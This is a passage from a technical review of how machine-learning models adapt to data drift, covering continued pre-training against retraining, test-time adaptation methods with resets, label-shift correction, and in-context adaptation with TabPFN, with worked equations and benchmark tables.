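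Old pages also get more training over time. When half the data in each update is old, a page from the second month can return in every later update. By the end, the second month has received about five times as much training as the last month. A team could correct this by replaying early months less often. On PyTorch, replay that favoured recent months did better than replay that divided the old data evenly, but on NumPy it did worse.

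Data filters can add to the bias towards the past. A team that uses the same old CLIP model to select each year's image-caption pairs may discard some of the new material its update was meant to add. The effect on performance is less certain. Such filtering made retrained models worse at matching dated pairs, but Garg and colleagues report that continued models did better with filtered data (68.5% against 55.5% on same-year pairs).

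Filters can also distort experiments in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues left out a standard quality filter because its makers had trained it on pages from all periods, including text written by recent language models. Using it on a 2013 crawl would have let the early models benefit from later information.

### When is a fresh start worth the cost?

Retraining from scratch is the usual standard of comparison, but models can do better. Models that trained only on new data outperformed the series of retrained language models on current web text, programming questions and PyTorch. The retrained models used equal amounts of text from every month, which suits stable subjects better than changing ones, and they were up to two years old when tested.

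The retrained image-text models may also have been weaker than they could have been. On the medium-sized web dataset, a continued model with extra training scored 30.0% on ImageNet, while the retrained one scored 25.5% with three times the computation. A continued model could therefore match a retrained model like this one and still perform worse than a carefully tuned new one.

The retrained language model still scored slightly higher on general ability, averaging 50.6% on 22 standard tasks, compared with 50.1% for the best continued model. Part of this gap may come from starting the continued models on so much text from May 2013. When the researchers took the model trained on that text and trained it on all the remaining months at once, it reached only 49.9%.

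Some changes still require a new model. The TiC-LM experiments used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, for all eleven years of data, although vocabulary changed in that time. Replacing the tokenizer or redesigning the network usually loses much of the benefit of the old weights.

Retraining from scratch also creates work that these comparisons leave out. The new encoder starts from different weights, so teams that depend on it usually have to rebuild their search indexes or classifiers. Continued training might spare them some of that work, but the longer it goes on, the further the embeddings can move from the original ones.

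## Can a model adapt to drift without repeating its pre-training?

A model can adapt to some kinds of drift without repeating its pre-training. Updating a few of its weights during use can recover much of the accuracy it loses on blurred or foggy pictures, but most methods that do this eventually perform worse than no adaptation unless the system keeps restoring the original weights. A change in class frequencies requires only a correction to the model's output. If labels keep arriving, developers can refit the last layer or give recent labelled examples to a frozen model that can learn from its input. These methods take far less computation than continued pre-training, but they rely on features that the encoder already computes.

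### Updating weights on unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, without labels. The simplest version adjusts batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales each internal feature h:

output = γ (h − μ)/s + β

Here μ and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are weights learned in training. After training, a network normally keeps using the μ and s of its training data. Fog lowers a picture's contrast, which changes the features' mean and spread, so later layers receive values outside their usual range. Recomputing μ and s from each new batch of pictures largely corrects this.

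Tent, the method on which many later ones build, also trains γ and β to make the model's predictions more confident. It lowers their entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

which is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. The formula contains no label, so it treats wrong predictions in the same way as right ones. Suppose a classifier gives a blurred photo of a stork a 60% probability of being a heron. Let p be that probability and z = log[p/(1 − p)] its log-odds. If training could adjust z directly, a step of size η would change it to

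z + η z p(1 − p)

This always moves z away from zero. With η = 1, the probability of "heron" rises to 0.62 after one step and 0.90 after ten, even though the bird is a stork.

The error can spread because all pictures share the same weights. Suppose the batch contains a second stork, which the classifier labels correctly but gives a 45% probability of being a "heron", and the only adjustable weight adds the same amount to both pictures' log-odds of "heron". The first picture pushes that weight up by 0.10 and the second pushes it down by 0.05, so it rises. Eventually the classifier labels the second stork a "heron" too, and from then on both pictures push the weight up. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) uses the term "model collapse" for the end state, in which the model assigns all inputs to a few classes.

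### Why restoring the old weights works so well

Early tests were too short to show how common collapse is. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a longer one, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), built from ImageNet photographs. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the earlier benchmark. Every image has two kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, and one gradually fades as the other grows from one image to the next. The researchers kept the difficulty constant, so harder images cannot explain a fall in accuracy.

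They also tested a deliberately crude remedy, RDumb, which restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the average accuracy across the earlier benchmark, a similar one with different kinds of damage, and three difficulty levels of CCC.

| Method | Earlier benchmark | CCC, medium difficulty | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 | 20.5 |
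| New μ and s only | 31.5 | 27.9 | 28.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 | 25.8 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

ETA skips uncertain and repetitive predictions when it lowers the entropy. It looked stable on the earlier benchmark but collapsed on CCC. RDumb uses the same loss, so the difference between ETA's 1.1% accuracy and RDumb's 38.9% comes from RDumb's resets. EATA adds a penalty to ETA for moving away from the original weights. It was the only earlier method with learned updates that avoided collapse on this network, but on a vision transformer it did worse than no adaptation (38.5% against 42.0%).

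Resetting a model sacrifices little accuracy because it adapts again quickly. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined slowly. A model that is reset every 1,000 steps therefore stays near its best accuracy most of the time.

Newer methods have improved on fixed resets, mostly on the hardest data. Lim and colleagues added several remedies to ROID, a method that keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones. They measured accuracy on CCC.

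| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA, a 2025 method | 50.9 | 40.9 | 13.7 |
| ROID with adaptive, partial resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

The last method, their own, resets the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated. For each batch, it averages the class scores, turns them into probabilities p̂ₖ and computes

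C = Σ p̂ₖ log p̂ₖ

With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 if all the probabilities are equal and −2.3 if only ten classes share them equally. When C rises above its own running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and more of them the further C has risen. Earlier layers keep what they have learned. In a separate comparison on part of the data, the full method averaged 38.3% accuracy. Resetting at fixed times reduced this to 35.9%, and resetting every layer reduced it to 35.4%. The researchers chose their settings on a small part of CCC-Hard, the test where the method gained most. Accuracy on that test is still only 22%.

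Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, also replaced the fixed schedule with drift detection and gained 2 to 3 points over RDumb at medium difficulty.

Without labels, a detector cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a real surge in one class. Lim and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a lasting surge also raises the running average, and unnecessary resets improved accuracy in one of their tests.

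### Does a momentum teacher prevent collapse?

Many test-time methods use a momentum teacher to stabilize the model's training targets. On an unlabeled data stream, the teacher's predictions may be the only targets, so nothing external corrects the mistakes the teacher and model pass to each other. After 10,000 steps at the usual momentum of 0.999, the original weights have almost no direct influence on the teacher.

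*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) repeated the usual test sequences 20 times and found that averaging only delays collapse. It proposes freezing the teacher at its original weights. With batches of 64 images, this raised the average accuracy of four methods over five long tests by 2.4 to 12.2 points.

RDumb still had the highest average in that comparison, 53.3%, while the unadapted model had 36.4%. Recomputing μ and s alone gave 46.4%, and only one of the four methods with a frozen teacher, AdaContrast, did better. With batches of ten images, however, AdaContrast had the highest average, 48.8%, compared with 46.2% for RDumb.

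A frozen teacher also limits how far the student can adapt. On the repeated ImageNet sequence, freezing the teacher lowered the accuracy of CoTTA, the method that introduced momentum teachers to this field, from 52.8% to 35.4%. But Sójka and colleagues expect an averaged teacher to lose its advantage eventually. In one experiment, a very slowly averaged teacher was ahead of the frozen one after 20 repetitions but well behind it after 100.

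These tests use artificially damaged photographs or changes of style, such as paintings and sketches, with a fixed list of classes. None uses dated data to track change over time. Test-time adaptation also cannot detect when a label has changed its meaning or a new class has appeared. If a classifier mistakes pictures of surgical masks for scarves, lowering the entropy of its predictions makes it more confident in that mistake.

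A change in class frequencies can distort the features even in the simplest version. Suppose a feature is 1 for herons and −1 for storks. In a balanced batch, μ is 0 and s is 1, so normalisation changes nothing. If 90% of the batch are herons, μ is 0.8 and s is 0.6, so herons are normalised to 0.33 and storks to −3. The herons are now much closer to the boundary at zero, although the birds' appearance has not changed.

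### Correcting the output for new class frequencies

If only the class frequencies have changed, the correction from the clinic example is enough. With pₖ as the old share of class k and qₖ as the new one, its general form is

P_new(k|x) = P_old(k|x) (qₖ/pₖ) / Σⱼ P_old(j|x) (qⱼ/pⱼ)

The correction can be large for a rare class. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients have the illness. It flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. Suppose tests on the training data show that it flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of the others. The new share q must then satisfy

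0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q) = 0.05

so q is 8.3%, well above the share that the classifier flags. Now take a patient to whom the classifier gives a 2% probability of pneumonia. The two ratios are 0.083/0.001 = 83 for pneumonia and 0.917/0.999 = 0.92 for its absence. The corrected probability is 0.02 × 83 / (0.02 × 83 + 0.98 × 0.92), or about 65%.

With more classes, there is one such equation for each predicted class, and the method solves them by inverting the matrix of rates at which the classifier confuses one class with another. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a second family of methods, based on maximum likelihood. A common procedure starts from the old shares, corrects every prediction with the formula above, averages the corrected probabilities to get each class's new share, and repeats. In the clinic example, one round lowers the estimated share of illness A from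 0.50 to 0.46, and further rounds bring it to the correct 0.1. Unlike matrix inversion, this procedure needs calibrated probabilities.

Both methods become unreliable when the classifier can barely distinguish two classes. In the clinic, 33% of patients have a rash, and with 1,000 patients this figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing that error by the difference between the two rash rates, 0.6 and 0.3, gives a standard error of 5 points in the estimated share of A. If the rates were 0.35 and 0.30, it would be almost 30 points. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove grows in the same way as the confusion matrix gets closer to having no inverse.

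### When the classes also look different

The estimate can be badly wrong if P(X|Y) has changed. Suppose pneumonia is still at 0.1% in January, but the hospital has bought a new X-ray machine and the classifier now flags 4.9% of healthy patients. It again flags 5% of all patients, so the equation again gives q = 8.3%. The correction multiplies everyone's odds of pneumonia by 90, even though the odds have not changed. The share of flagged patients alone cannot distinguish this case from a real outbreak.

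Such combined changes are common. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) gives the example of hospitals with different equipment. Visual inspection also suggested that the images in CIFAR-10 and in a later collection of the same ten classes may look too different for even a relaxed version of the assumption to hold. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out that during the COVID-19 epidemic the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment, patients' ages and the virus itself.

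Researchers tested 13 adaptation methods, including Tent, on 560 pairs of training and test distributions from 14 image, text and tabular datasets. In each pair, the classes looked different in the training and test data, and in most pairs the researchers also changed the class frequencies artificially. Many methods helped when the frequencies stayed the same but did worse than an unadapted classifier when the frequencies changed severely.

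One addition balances the classes during adaptation, using predicted labels for the new data. Another corrects the final output with estimated class shares. Using both often recovered 2 to 10 points when class frequencies changed a lot, and made less than half a point's difference otherwise. Correcting for class frequencies can therefore still help when appearance changes moderately, although these figures don't separate the effects of the two additions.

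### Refitting the last layer

A few recent labels make a wider range of corrections possible. The frequency correction multiplies the probability of class k by qₖ/pₖ, which is the same as adding log(qₖ/pₖ) to the constant bₖ in a linear classifier's score, wₖ · f(x) + bₖ. This shifts the boundaries between classes but cannot rotate them. Refitting the last layer on recent labels also changes wₖ, so it can adapt to a change in P(Y|X) as well, such as the move from masquerade masks to surgical ones.

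The number of labels limits how many weights can be refit reliably. With ten classes and embeddings of 768 numbers, the last layer has 7,690 weights, only ten of which are the constants bₖ. A hundred labels may be enough to adjust the constants, but refitting the full layer on them could easily cause overfitting. A compromise is to refit the full layer but penalize changes to the old weights, much as MAS does for an encoder, and to lower the penalty as labels accumulate.

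Labelling a random sample also finds few examples of rare classes. At a pneumonia rate of 8.3%, 50 random patients include about four with the illness. A team can label more of the patients whom the classifier flags, but the sample then overstates how common the illness is, and the team has to correct for that when it fits the constants.

Sójka and colleagues note that freezing the encoder and learning only the classifier is already common in continual learning. Retraining worked well in Duan's tests of model updates, but those tests changed the encoder rather than the data, so retraining may recover less performance when the data drifts.

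### Giving a frozen model recent examples

Some models can use new labels without refitting. TabPFN, a transformer for tables, takes a set of labelled rows, called its context, together with the rows it has to classify, and makes all its predictions in one pass. Its developers pre-trained it on millions of artificial tables so that it learned a general procedure for predicting labels from examples. On a data stream, the model's weights stay fixed and only the context changes.

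In *Bridging Streaming Continual Learning via In-Context Large Tabular Models*, Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2026) argue that adapting then means choosing which rows to keep. Recent rows follow the current distribution, while older and more varied ones preserve earlier patterns. In previous work, they found that TabPFN with a simple summary of the stream outperformed Adaptive Random Forest on seven standard benchmarks.

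Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, changed the pre-training so that the model could anticipate drift. The model trains on artificial tables, each generated by a structural causal model, a network in which every variable is computed from others through weighted connections plus noise. A second network takes the date as input and changes some of those weights over time. After training on about 30 million such tables, the model can look for a trend in a new dataset and continue it. If the boundary between two classes lies at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive periods, a classifier that ignores dates might place it near 2.5, while one that continues the trend would place it at 5 in the next period.

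On 18 datasets, this achieved 74.4% accuracy on later periods, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. Most of the gain came from the eight artificial datasets, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.4%. On the ten real ones, it rose from 71.2% to 73.6%, and AUROC barely changed (0.820 to 0.822). Helli and colleagues acknowledge that real shifts may be more complicated than their artificial ones. The computation the model needs grows with the square of the number of rows, so it suits only small datasets.

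### Bringing back an old context

A first in, first out (FIFO) context keeps only the latest rows, so it loses old patterns that later return. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recall or Relearn?*, using TabPFN v2 on artificial streams. Just after an old pattern returned, accuracy was 17% to 51% with a FIFO context and at least 99% with rows saved from the pattern's earlier appearance.

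A method called MICE (Mixture of In-Context Experts) cuts the stream into segments wherever the error rate changes and stores up to 12 contexts. It adds a segment to an existing context if using that context would raise the error on the segment by no more than about two percentage points. For each new batch, the frozen model makes a prediction from every stored context and from several recent windows. MICE weights each prediction by exp(−10ℓ), where ℓ is that context's loss on the last labelled batch. If two contexts have losses of 0.2 and 0.5, the better one gets 95% of their combined weight.

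On real streams, the best two contexts typically differed by only about 0.01, which gives a 52% to 48% split. Small fluctuations can therefore change which one ranks first, so MICE mixes the result with the FIFO prediction, based on how well each has performed over roughly the last ten batches. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | 29 real streams | 24 artificial streams |
|---|---|---|
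| Adaptive Random Forest | 73.4 | 67.7 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 81.7 | 76.4 |
| TabPFN v2, context emptied after drift alarms | 81.5 | 84.1 |
| TabPFN v2, latest 1,000 rows (FIFO) | 83.3 | 61.9 |
| MICE | 83.8 | 86.4 |

MICE was more accurate than FIFO on 24 of the 29 real streams and never more than 0.23 points worse. The largest gain was 4.7 points on Rialto, a stream with a daily cycle. The 29 streams come from only 13 sources, because the researchers split long ones into segments, so the 24 wins are not independent. On nine segments from two other sources, the two methods were practically equal, at 98.59% and 98.57%.

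A longer window is often a better choice. FIFO with 3,000 rows was more accurate than a close variant of MICE on 21 of the 29 real streams and took less than half the time, but the variant was 0.31 points ahead on average because of large gains on a few sharply drifting streams. Storing old contexts helps only if the pattern is slow to relearn. Some artificial patterns took 50 new rows to relearn, and others took more than 1,000.

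Drift-Resilient TabPFN builds on an older version of TabPFN than its competitors here do, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that learning to anticipate drift is useless.

All the methods in the table received correct labels one batch late. If labels take months to arrive, or never do, the model cannot learn from its context that P(Y|X) has changed.

### When the features no longer separate the classes

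Every method in this section needs features that still differ between the cases the model must now tell apart. In the plant-disease example, healthy and diseased leaves get the same embedding, so neither a frequency correction nor a refitted last layer can separate them. Using the embeddings as rows for TabPFN would not help either, because identical rows get identical predictions.

Test-time adaptation can do slightly more because it changes weights inside the encoder. If an internal feature still responds weakly to colour, a larger γ could amplify it. But Tent only rescales and shifts existing features, and without labels its objective doesn't favour colour over anything else. The developers would therefore have to continue training the encoder or replace it.
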